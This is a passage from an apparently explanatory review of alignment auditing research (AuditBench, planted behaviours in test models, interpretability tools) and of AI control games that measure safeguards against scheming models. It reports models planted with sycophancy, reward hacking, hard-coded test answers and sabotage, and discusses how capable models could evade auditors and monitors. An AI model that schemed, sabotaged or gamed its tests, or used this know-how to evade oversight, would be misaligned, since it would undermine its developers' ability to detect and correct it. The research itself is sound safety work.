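The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it must reduce its findings to ten guesses. A language model then compares the guesses with a description of the planted behaviour, and the run succeeds if any guess matches. Each configuration gets 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs, and its score is the percentage that succeed.

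Four of the tools work without access to the network's internals:

- Prefilling, as in the 2025 game.
- User sampling, in which the target model writes the user's next message.
- Text completion, in which it continues a piece of text that is not formatted as a chat.
- Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that had already put the model through 106 standard scenarios.

Sheshadri and colleagues made three more tools by automating the first three of these. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent gets back all the target model's answers.

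The remaining five read or change the network's internal activity. One uses a sparse autoencoder, and another, the logit lens, shows which words the network rates as likely partway through its computation. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activity in plain words. The last two are forms of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activity while it answers. The honesty version computes that direction from an honest and a dishonest reply, much as researchers built the probes for sleeper agents. The other uses a direction associated with confessing.

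### Which tools helped

| Tool added to plain chat | Successful runs (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0 |
| User sampling, automated | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without automation | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Petri summaries and transcripts | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

These figures are corrected from the first release, which gave about 37 per cent for plain chat and more than 50 per cent for the best tools. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that many models trained with KTO sometimes went on to write the user's next message after their own reply. On average, 11 per cent of the pairs in the training data had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. The researchers retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment, and the main results held up. Still, researchers who plant a behaviour in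 a model may not know everything else that is wrong with it.

The automated tools mostly did best on models trained on documents. Text completion succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models that were trained less strongly against confessing, and in 82.6 per cent on those trained more strongly. Its overall average of 58 per cent implies a success rate of only about 31 per cent on models trained on conversations. A benchmark containing only document-trained models would have made the problem look nearly solved. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

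It is also hard to say how much of the gain comes from the tools themselves. The limit of 25,000 tokens applies only to the agent's own writing, so when a tool has a helper write 100 prompts, the agent gets a lot of extra work that doesn't count towards the limit. None of the 13 configurations gave plain chat the same kind of help. Petri came closest, but its scenarios were fixed and mostly about opportunities for sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. An agent with automated chat prompts might have closed some of the gap.

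The five interpretability tools helped most on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had weaker training against confession. The tools averaged 46.9 per cent on these models, compared with 40.2 per cent for plain chat. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same weaker training, and did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than plain chat on models with stronger training against confession. Activation oracles and the confession version of steering were the most useful, while honesty steering made results worse on every group of models.

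Even the gain of 6.7 points on the easiest models may be somewhat overstated, because Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the 56 models to develop and adjust the tools and also included those 12 in the results. Six of the 12 were among the 14 easiest models.

Some tools had large effects on particular models that don't show in the averages. One of the planted behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. On the easiest version, the agent found this in one of 16 runs with plain chat, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance, which gave the agent a topic to ask about. But automated text completion and automated prefilling each found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs without looking inside the network.

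### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They ran each one on a fixed set of prompts and asked a language model whether the output revealed the behaviour. Several tools that did well on this simpler test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

Agents often underuse a good tool or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Automated text completion reliably uncovered some behaviours in document-trained models, but agents writing their own prompts uncovered them in only about 15 per cent of runs. Agents with prefilling often made the model start its response with words it would probably have used anyway.

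Misleading output can also distract an agent from an approach that was working. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of them spent some of those questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with Petri identified a model's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat. But they identified a model's strong concern for animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for plain chat. Honesty steering caused a similar problem by producing confessions to faults the models did not have.

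Finally, an agent may see the evidence and still not understand it. For the model that hard-codes answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. Agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for hard-coded answers. Petri's summaries described another model as becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but agents reported it as sycophancy.

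The gap supports Marks's choice of measure, since a tool that looks good on its own may be useless in an audit. It also means a low score can reflect a weak agent or an awkward interface as much as a bad method. Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw output from the interpretability tools was too long and noisy to use until they filtered it. They expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

### Other audits in 2026

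Researchers soon used *AuditBench* to test new tools, including two for model diffing in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*. One of them subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest component of the difference. That component is the same kind of simple change that a rank-1 adapter makes, and the planted behaviour is concentrated in it. The method did substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but was close to the baseline on models trained on conversations.

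The other method needs no access to the weights. It compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next word and exaggerates the differences, which brings out words the fine-tuned model would normally be unlikely to produce. It performed about as well. It can also work with a version of the model prompted to be safe in place of the original. In April 2026, Anthropic tried a different approach called introspection adapters, which it describes as training a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. The adapters also worked on models that had been through very different fine-tuning.

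Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has it in some hidden form. They train the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random fraction p of the trainable numbers change. They then calculate

R = (score after training the fraction p) / (score after training all of them),

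where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A high R suggests that the behaviour was already there. On seven *AuditBench* models, chosen because they clearly showed their planted behaviour, the method distinguished each one from the original model. The training examples only had to be on a related topic.

The method also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the numbers trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two. An auditor has to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, though, and Kane and colleagues have not yet measured whether the method helps in a realistic audit, which is Marks's standard.

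Anthropic also tested the kind of audit it performs on its own products before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person working with an auditing agent three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the result applies only to models that sabotage openly.

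Interpretability tools did less well on behaviours that arise naturally. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had agents collect thousands of unexpected behaviours, such as odd coding mistakes. The agents edited the prompt and measured whether each behaviour became more or less common. A second set of agents then had to predict the effect of a given edit. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a similar tool that describes internal activity in words.

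None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually described the behaviour and the part of the prompt that might have caused it, but the transcript already showed both, and the output almost never stated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these behaviours were simpler than the ones Anthropic investigates in its products, and that auditors often want to know what a model believed, which is a different question. Still, success at finding planted behaviours did not carry over to explaining natural ones. A separate problem is whether planted behaviours are easier to find because of how researchers plant them.

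### Weaknesses of the score

In a comment on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Fabien Roger, a co-author of the 2025 game paper, questioned whether success rates are the right thing to improve. Research on AI capabilities advances by combining many small improvements, and progress on one benchmark usually means progress on others. Roger predicted that an auditing technique will instead often work nearly every time on some test models and almost never on others. He therefore cares less about raising an agent's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent than about finding models that defeat every existing method, and then finding techniques that reliably work on them.

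*AuditBench* partly supports his claim. With the right tool, successful audits of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation rose from one in 16 to 15 in 16, and audits of the model that favours Anthropic's staff went from rarely succeeding to 14 or 15 successes. But the sparse autoencoder's eight successes out of 16 and the combined agents' 42 per cent in the original game are intermediate results.

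Roger's point affects how to read the averages. If a tool completely solves one behaviour that plain chat never finds, and changes nothing else, the overall score rises by about 7 points, because there are 14 behaviours. A tool that helps slightly with all 14 could get the same score but be much less useful. The averages are also less precise than 896 runs would suggest. If the runs were all independent, chance would typically move a score of 35.5 per cent by about 1.6 points. If every model were either always or never solved, 16 runs on a model would give no more information than one, and the score would typically move by more than 6 points on a new set of 56 models.

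Marks agreed with Roger that building good test models is the hard part, but said agents are still necessary because researchers can use a game to measure progress only if they can repeat it during a project. He also said he probably took the continuous score more seriously than Roger did.

The results also depend on who does the auditing. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the same post, pointed out that a tool might greatly help AI agents by making up for effort or initiative they lack, while a person could get the same result by working harder. The success of the automated tools in *AuditBench* fits this well, since much of what they did was write prompts the agent could have written itself. A much more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might gain little from these tools and more from others, so researchers would need to rank the tools again with each new generation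 of agents.

The same auditor can get different results if it has different information. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), researchers gave Petri various resources, including a codebase, and had it audit coding agents for sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with harmful instructions. The behaviours it elicited could depend on which resources it had. Researchers who know what is hidden in the test models may also influence results by accidentally writing instructions that point the auditor towards it. Such hints could make the audit easier, because, as Marks notes, most of the work is thinking of the right hypothesis.

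Planted faults are useful mainly because they let researchers measure recall, the share of existing faults that an auditor finds. On an ordinary model, people can check whether the reported faults are real, which measures precision, but they cannot count the ones the auditor missed. *AuditBench* measures recall and largely ignores precision. An agent that makes one right guess and nine wrong ones gets full marks, but a company using that agent would have to investigate all ten. Some of the nine may also be real faults, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove those that Llama already had.

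Treutlein and colleagues included harmless models, which is one way to measure false alarms. They used only two, however, so an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

One commenter on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* would still hesitate to call a model aligned if it passed an audit that found planted faults 100 per cent of the time. Unlike a planted fault, a capable model working against its auditors could evade detection by exploiting whatever their tools fail to measure.

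Marks himself worries about tools that work only on planted faults, and he suggests also testing auditors on models whose faults became known after release. Examples include Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was prone to reward hacking, and a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it was sycophantic. An auditor that missed these faults would clearly have a problem, but the test could not show how many others it had missed, because it would include only faults that somebody had already noticed.

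## How closely test models resemble real misaligned models

An auditing tool can find a planted fault by detecting either the fault itself or traces that researchers left in the model when they planted it. Suppose two tools each find 60 per cent of the faults in a benchmark, but one responds to sycophancy and the other to any model whose latest training texts were all about one topic. The second tool would be useless on a model that became sycophantic during a company's ordinary training. The meaning of a high auditing score therefore depends on how closely the test models resemble models with faults that nobody planted.

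### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually plant a fault by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on thousands of texts about one thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this affects the model even when it is reading about something else. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and recorded the internal activity h at each of the first few words. They then calculated

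d = average of (h(fine-tuned) − h(original)).

The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but when the researchers translated d into words, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model. Adding d to a model's activity while it wrote also made it bring up the topic in answers to unrelated requests. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

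An AI agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The test models included several with emergent misalignment and many that had learned false facts from invented documents.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. The fine-tuning texts all share a topic, so a model can predict them slightly better by keeping that topic active all the time. When they removed the direction d, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of the three models they tested got better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no such trace, so an auditor can't expect to find one in a product whose fault arose during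 that training.

Mixing even one unrelated text into the fine-tuning data for every ten on the topic substantially weakened the traces, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this research as a reason for planting each *AuditBench* behaviour in more than one way.

### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Two ways of planting a behaviour may not be enough. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training recipes to plant three harmless quirks. The quirks were a preference for Italian food, a habit of bringing up submarines in any discussion of military matters, and a belief in eight false facts about baking, such as that cakes need a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The first version of the study covered 54 models, each based on one of two open models with about a billion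 parameters.

Six of the recipes fine-tune a finished model on example conversations, invented documents or pairs of answers, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. Training on pairs, known as direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to give the other. The seventh recipe repeats a stage of the model's original training instead of adding a separate fine-tuning step, and the quirk appears in less than 2.5 per cent of that stage's roughly 378,000 pairs. This is closer to how a company might give a model a quirk by accident.

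A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. They tried activation oracles, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and steering with activation differences like those Minder and colleagues used. In the main tests, every tool could compare the model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk.

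The table gives the logit lens results for five of the submarine models. The last column shows the average probability the tool gave to words related to the quirk.

| Training recipe | Military prompts that brought up submarines (per cent) | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Original training with the quirk included | 80.5 | 0.034 |
| Later DPO, with unrelated data | 77.5 | 0.095 |
| Later DPO, quirk data only | 74.9 | 0.208 |
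| Later example conversations, with unrelated data | 76.6 | 0.162 |
| Later example conversations, quirk data only | 75.2 | 0.687 |

The models behave almost identically, but the quirk is about 20 times as visible in the last model as in the first. For other combinations of quirk and tool, the ratio between the most and least readable models varied, with a minimum of 1.2. The ranking of the recipes also varied by quirk. The most consistent result was that including the quirk in the original training produced the lowest or nearly the lowest scores with activation oracles and steering, whatever the quirk. The logit lens gave a different result for the Italian food quirk.

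Adding unrelated data didn't reliably make quirks harder to read. With activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to read in four comparisons and easier in two, even though Szablewski and colleagues used ten times as much of it as Minder and colleagues had needed to see an effect. When a language model wrote the submarine training data from scratch, the quirk was harder to read with every recipe and all three tools tested. Switching to the other base model clearly changed the order of the recipes in two of four comparisons. Shuffling the training data made little difference, which suggests that the other effects weren't random variation, but the researchers checked this for only one quirk.

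The tools did much worse without an earlier version of the model for comparison, which outside auditors often lack. Sparse autoencoders did badly even with that comparison. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, only one of 12 models scored above the noise.

By October 2026 the study had grown to 61 models plus 96 "students" that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers. The students showed their quirks about as often as the models they copied, but activation oracles identified the students' quirks 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for the directly trained models. This is further evidence that models can behave similarly but differ in how visible the behaviour is inside the network.

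Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include many training recipes, match how strongly the models show a behaviour, and never treat the result for one model as meaningful by itself. *AuditBench* has a good variety of behaviours but does not match how strongly its models show them. Some of the difference in difficulty between its document-trained and conversation-trained models could therefore come from differences in how often they misbehave. The *Lottery* models are tiny and their quirks are harmless. A large model that hides a dangerous goal might be easier or harder to interpret than any of these models.

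### Damage to the rest of the model

Planting a fault can also change unrelated parts of the model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports two to three weeks of tests on three sets of public models. One set came from *AuditBench*, another had emergent misalignment, and the third had learned to play characters such as a poet or a mathematician. The researchers compared each model with the one it was made from, using standard tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and unnecessary refusals. They also measured perplexity on a million tokens of web text and scored the coherence of each model's preferences from 0 to 1. They expect coherent preferences to matter for most useful AI agents and most dangerous ones.

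Preference coherence fell significantly in almost every model. Most of the models still did well on general knowledge, but many followed instructions less well and predicted web text less accurately. None stayed close to its original model on every measure. After one *AuditBench* model was trained to defer to users, it correctly used the section for private reasoning before its answer only 56 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent. It sometimes filled the section with stray words in Russian or Chinese.

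An *AuditBench* author replied that the reasoning was probably broken simply because the team had trained its models without reasoning and had given the Qwen models a chat format with no place for it. The team left reasoning out of the training because a model that reasons is harder to stop from revealing its secrets. The Qwen models, where Arcadia found the worst damage, also played little part in the research, whose main results came from versions of Llama.

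Another commenter found most of the other evidence "quite weak". They argued that perplexity on web text is a poor measure for a chatbot, which no longer has to predict web pages. General knowledge fell noticeably only in models trained to be poetic, funny or flattering, and we wouldn't expect those to answer exam questions in the usual way. Some loss of instruction-following is unsurprising for similar reasons. The commenter thought the drop in preference coherence might point to something real.

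These objections are mostly convincing. A model trained to speak as a poet should differ from an ordinary assistant, and the difference doesn't matter to someone studying how training changes a model's character. But the commenter agreed that some planted quirks are too conspicuous for a test of auditing. Arcadia's strongest evidence for this came from counting how often models repeated their training data.

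### Leaked training data

Half of the *AuditBench* models were trained on invented documents in which the fictional PRISM-4 comes from a company called Nexus Research. Arcadia collected 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions of these models, and 15.2 per cent mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus. One model had flattery as its planted behaviour. Asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, it answered that the author was fascinated by PRISM-4's habit of praising people.

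The researchers examined 300 of these leaks. In 41 per cent, the prompt had nothing to do with AI or the model, and about half of those answers also described the hidden behaviour as established fact. If the sample is representative, about 3 per cent of all completions revealed the behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt.

Leakage may explain some of the automated tools' success on document-trained *AuditBench* models, since those tools send up to 100 prompts at a time. However, the leakage rate could differ for the Llama models, and Arcadia left out the instruction that tells a model during an audit that it is PRISM-4.

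A small team of independent researchers, replying to Arcadia Alignment, described a tool that looks for leaks directly. It gives the model many short openings to continue, then measures the perplexity of each continuation twice, once with the model that wrote it and once with a trusted reference model. It ranks the continuations by

gap = perplexity for the reference model − perplexity for the tested model.

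Suppose a sentence about PRISM-4's flattery has a perplexity of 30 for the reference model and 5 for the tested model, while an ordinary sentence about the weather scores 12 and 11 (all invented figures). The gaps are 25 and 1, so the sentence about PRISM-4 ranks first. A large gap means that the text is far more predictable to the tested model than to the reference model, often because the tested model was fine-tuned on something very similar. For many public test models, including some with backdoors, a continuation that reveals the planted behaviour appears in the top 10 or 100, and sometimes it is an exact copy of a training text.

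On *AuditBench*, an auditor that could read the top-ranked continuations found the planted behaviour 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 58 per cent for an auditor using the previous best tool. The new tool's developers report that it nearly always succeeds on the document-trained models.

The method's developers see this result as a warning, though a field that judged progress only by scores would count it as a clear advance. They expect that a future deceptive model would not leak in this way, because nobody would have trained it on documents describing its deception. They suggest that anyone building test models for audits should check that the models can resist this method.

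### Severity and two kinds of realism

Arcadia argues that researchers should judge a test model on three separate qualities. Severity is how strongly and reliably the model shows the fault in the situations where it should appear. Realism of training is how likely the fault is to arise and persist in a development process that a company might use. Realism of behaviour is whether the model otherwise acts like something a company might release. Realism of behaviour is the easiest to check because it mostly involves running ordinary tests, while realism of training is harder to check because outsiders know little about how companies train their products.

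How realistic a test model should be depends on the purpose of the study. Researchers testing a remedy may want a severe fault, as in the worst-case models described earlier. Researchers studying how a fault arises and what else comes with it need a realistic model. *On Model Organisms* similarly recommends that researchers be clear about whether they are studying a production model, the effects of a particular intervention, or models that have a certain property.

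The models in an auditing benchmark should be both hard to catch and realistic. A model trained never to confess is not hard to catch if it quotes its training documents when someone asks about a book. Arcadia hopes to make more realistic models by imitating companies' own training methods and by changing a model's motives instead of training the bad behaviour directly. It warns against treating its tests as a score to raise, since a model could pass all of them and still be unrealistic in some other way.

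### Training for several criteria at once

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) turns similar requirements into measurements. A test model should show its planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise, keep the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, and produce output that looks natural. The paper measures naturalness in two ways. In one test, a second AI model tries to tell the test model's reasoning from the original's, and 50 per cent accuracy means that it can't. The other test follows Minder and colleagues in turning the difference between the two models' internal activity into words, and counts how many of them relate to the planted behaviour.

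The first measurements covered 80 models from an existing collection called Pando, each of which follows a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' conversational ability was 86 per cent of the original model's, and their reasoning scored 47 per cent for naturalness. Retraining them with DPO improved both significantly. Some of the released models could only answer "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked one of them to explain its decision learned nothing, while a retrained model gave its reasons. Audits of the damaged models would therefore make ordinary questioning look less useful than it is, and interpretability tools look better by comparison.

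Wang and colleagues then trained their own models to show three biases in medical questions. One model, for example, favoured lower doses for Asian patients. DPO preserved more of the original's medical accuracy than training on example answers did, for all three biases. The researchers also tried merging, which moves a trained model part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

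The value q sets how much of its new training the model keeps. At q = 1 it keeps all of it, and at q = 0 it is the original model. One model was biased towards choosing aggressive treatment for young patients. This bias appeared in 72 per cent of relevant questions at q = 1, was no weaker at q = 0.8, and became too weak only at q = 0.6 and below. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the model's reasoning both recovered as q fell. For each bias, a merged model had the best overall score.

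Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the added data. One set of conversations was full of formatted lists, and about 11 per cent of the resulting models' reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original model. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing unless there is another reason for it. This conflicts with the advice of Minder and colleagues, but Wang's models had almost no readable traces to begin with, so there was little for mixing to remove. Researchers who plant a fault with invented documents may still need mixing.

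More realistic models were not consistently harder to audit. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent audit 163 of their medical models three times each. Among models with the racial bias, an interpretability tool revealed more about the bias in those that kept more medical accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that kept more conversational ability (−0.40). When the researchers reran tests on 19 of the *Lottery* models, the logit lens revealed quirks more easily in models that had kept more general knowledge (0.76).

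Damage can therefore hide a fault as well as expose it, so subtracting a fixed amount from an auditing score can't correct for unrealistic test models. Wang and colleagues note that these are only correlations. They also accept that their criteria are proxies for realism and that Goodhart's law could apply to them, as Arcadia had warned about its own tests.

### Faults that nobody planted

Marks suggests testing auditors on released models with known faults, which avoids the problem of planted faults. Nobody trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 on invented documents about reward hacking, so a tool cannot catch its reward hacking by finding those documents. Work on natural behaviours has had mixed results so far. The interpretability tools that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested did not help agents explain such behaviours, but Kane, Jiao and colleagues' method confirmed one fault in a released Qwen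 model.

Natural faults are also difficult to use, because few are well documented and the best known have been in the news. An AI auditor trained on those reports might name the fault without investigating, so researchers would need obscure faults or an auditor trained before the fault became public. They would also need an earlier version of the model to use any tool that works by comparing the two.

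A few naturally occurring faults could still show whether to trust a ranking of tools based on planted ones. Sycophancy would be a good place to start, because *AuditBench* planted it in test models and at least one company has accidentally released a sycophantic model. If the tool that is best at finding planted sycophancy does no better than simply chatting with the model when the sycophancy is accidental, the tool was probably detecting how the researchers planted the fault.

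## Simulated control games between attackers and defenders

A test of auditors depends on how realistic the planted faults are. In a control game, the players instead assume that the model is hostile and measure how much harm it can do despite its developer's safeguards.

The approach comes largely from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group led by Buck Shlegeris. He explains in Filan's interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024) that developers could be safe from deliberate misbehaviour because their models never attempt it, or because the models would fail even if they tried as hard as they could. Alignment research tries to ensure the first, and control research the second.

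AI companies have begun to plan on the same assumption. In its new roadmap, Google DeepMind assumes for security planning that a powerful AI agent could be misaligned and actively try to evade oversight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). DeepMind says current models have not shown this kind of misalignment, according to eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents*.

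### Who plays, and what counts as harm

The blue team chooses the safeguards and must still get useful work out of the model. The red team plays the hostile AI by prompting or training the model to cause harm, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe in Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The game also needs a referee who can tell whether harm occurred in a run, including harm the blue team missed.

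Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, says in the interview that the red team should look for the best plan any AI could follow rather than imitate an evil AI, just as cryptographers design for the best possible attack and ignore the psychology of likely attackers. But the model has to carry out the plan itself, on tasks the red team has not seen. In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris explains that a defence's score depends on how often the model actually produces a harmful action that would get past it, so the defence does not score zero just because such an action exists.

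Real harm would defeat the purpose of the test, so the red team aims for a harmless equivalent. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) lists three broad classes of harm that DeepMind wants to prevent: loss of control over a model, sabotage of the work it is doing, and direct harm such as the destruction of critical assets. The game's designers have to turn one of these into an event the referee can recognise.

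In Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, a reporter describes a party version played at a conference on AI control. Each player scored points for completing a secret task and for correctly reporting other players' suspicious behaviour, and lost points for false alarms. Without that penalty, a player could have done well by reporting everybody.

### Why the game needs two scores

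Developers could prevent all harm from a model by never letting it do anything. They could get the most work out of it by removing every safeguard. Researchers therefore report one score for work done and another for harm prevented. Here are two invented defences:

| | Tasks completed (per cent) | Attacks stopped (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90 | 70 |
| Defence B | 80 | 95 |

Defence A completes 100 more of the 1,000 tasks than defence B, but it lets through 30 of 100 attacks, while B lets through five. Each is better on one score, so neither wins outright. A new defence that completed 92% of the tasks and stopped 96% of the attacks would beat both, and everyone could agree that it was progress.

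To choose between A and B, a developer has to decide how much harm matters compared with work. Suppose a completed task is worth 1, a successful attack costs c, and the model attacks on a fraction f of its tasks. The average value of a task is then

A: 0.90 − 0.30fc

B: 0.80 − 0.05fc

B is better when fc is greater than 0.4. If the model attacks once in every 1,000 tasks, B is better when a successful attack does more harm than 400 completed tasks do good. A might be acceptable if the worst outcome is a deleted file that somebody can restore, but even B may be far too weak if the worst outcome is a catastrophe. Averaging the two scores, which gives 80 for A and 87.5 for B, treats a point of work as equal to a point of safety whatever the stakes.

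The safety score also depends on what happens after the blue team catches the model. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* recommends counting a catch as a win, because clear evidence of a hostile model would make a shutdown much more likely. If every attack either succeeds or gets caught, and the developer withdraws the model after the first catch, the chance of any harm is the chance that the first attack succeeds, which is 30 per cent with A and 5 per cent with B. If the developer keeps using the model, 20 independent attacks on B have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

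A simulation can't show which of these a company would do. Transformer warns that companies could easily dismiss alarming behaviour that falls short of catastrophe.

Researchers usually measure the work score with a cooperative model, but a hostile model might do its tasks badly on purpose. Carlsmith points out that it could withhold good research even from people who could recognise it. Shlegeris has said that control researchers mostly studied how to prevent concentrated catastrophes because that problem is technically simpler, and that he hopes to see more work on getting useful research out of hostile models.

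### Why control is easier to measure than alignment

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks treats control as a separate field from alignment and calls it "substantially more numbers-go-uppy" by design. Control researchers can describe their job simply as making sure that scheming AIs fail to cause harm in standard test settings. A scheming AI hides its misalignment and works against safety measures to gain power.

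Good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment, because a scheming model would also behave well. Greenblatt adds that researchers don't know how models represent intentions or what would change them. They can't be sure whether training on better feedback would make a model more or less likely to work against them.

Researchers don't have to settle any of this before playing a control game. Redwood Research compares the approach to corporate security. A company can't guarantee that all its employees are loyal, so it tries to stay secure even if some are working against it.

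The same reasoning applies to probabilities. In *AI Control*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Shlegeris separates the probability that a model is scheming from the probability of catastrophe if it is. The risk from scheming is the product of the two:

P(catastrophe) = P(scheming) × P(catastrophe if scheming).

Suppose experts disagree about whether the chance of scheming is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, but a control game reliably shows that a schemer would cause a catastrophe only 2 per cent of the time. The overall risk is then between 0.02 and 1 per cent, and would be 2 per cent even if the model were certain to be scheming. Developers can therefore put an upper bound on the risk without agreeing on how likely scheming is.

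For this reason, supporters hope to use the score to judge risk once dangerous systems exist, as well as to direct research now. *Protocol evaluations* contrasts control games with tests by analogy, such as the sleeper agent experiments. A control game can use the model a company plans to deploy, with its actual safeguards.

Shah and colleagues would use the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. For a weak model, developers can argue that it could not cause severe harm even without safeguards. Once a model is capable of such harm, they have to show that the safeguards would prevent it, and a control game can provide evidence.

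The percentage from a game can understate the real risk. Redwood Research estimates that if a control evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1 per cent, the true figure is probably 5 to 20 per cent, because the evaluation may be flawed. This estimate is a judgement with no experiment behind it, but an error of that size could easily change whether a company should deploy the model.

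Shlegeris also hoped that regulators could require companies to pass such a test, because a simple contest gives a company less room to build a misleading case, deliberately or by accident, from several weak experiments. He later became less hopeful. He thinks that if AI surpasses human abilities within five years, it is more likely than not that no leading company will have clear evidence that its plans keep catastrophic risk below 1 per cent a year.

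### How good is the attacking team?

A high safety score may only mean that the red team missed the best attack. Shah and colleagues warn that stress tests are better at finding weaknesses than at providing guarantees. They cite a 2018 conference where researchers presented many defences against images altered to fool a classifier. Within months, another group designed stronger attacks that completely defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the other.

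Hill-climbing makes this problem worse. If a blue team keeps adjusting its safeguards against the same opponents, it may raise its score just by learning those opponents' habits. For tests of whether people can misuse a model, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team separate from the developers of the safeguards so that the two groups don't share blind spots. The same precaution makes sense in control games.

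Supporters also give the red team advantages that a real model would probably lack. Its members can study the safeguards, plan for a long time and try again after a failure, while a deployed model that fails once may not get another chance. A defence that works against such a red team should also work against an attacker without these advantages. Shlegeris compares this approach to Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

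But a game that favours the attacker can rank safeguards badly. Some easy measures would probably work well against an early schemer that plans poorly, yet they score badly against an opponent assumed to plan perfectly. A team that followed only the score would neglect them. Shlegeris would put most of the effort into the demanding version of the game, then use judgement to give the easy measures extra credit. He also admits that there is no clear-cut way to decide which models to treat as hostile. The method therefore still needs some judgement, though less than an evaluation of alignment does.

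### Missing opportunities and expiring results

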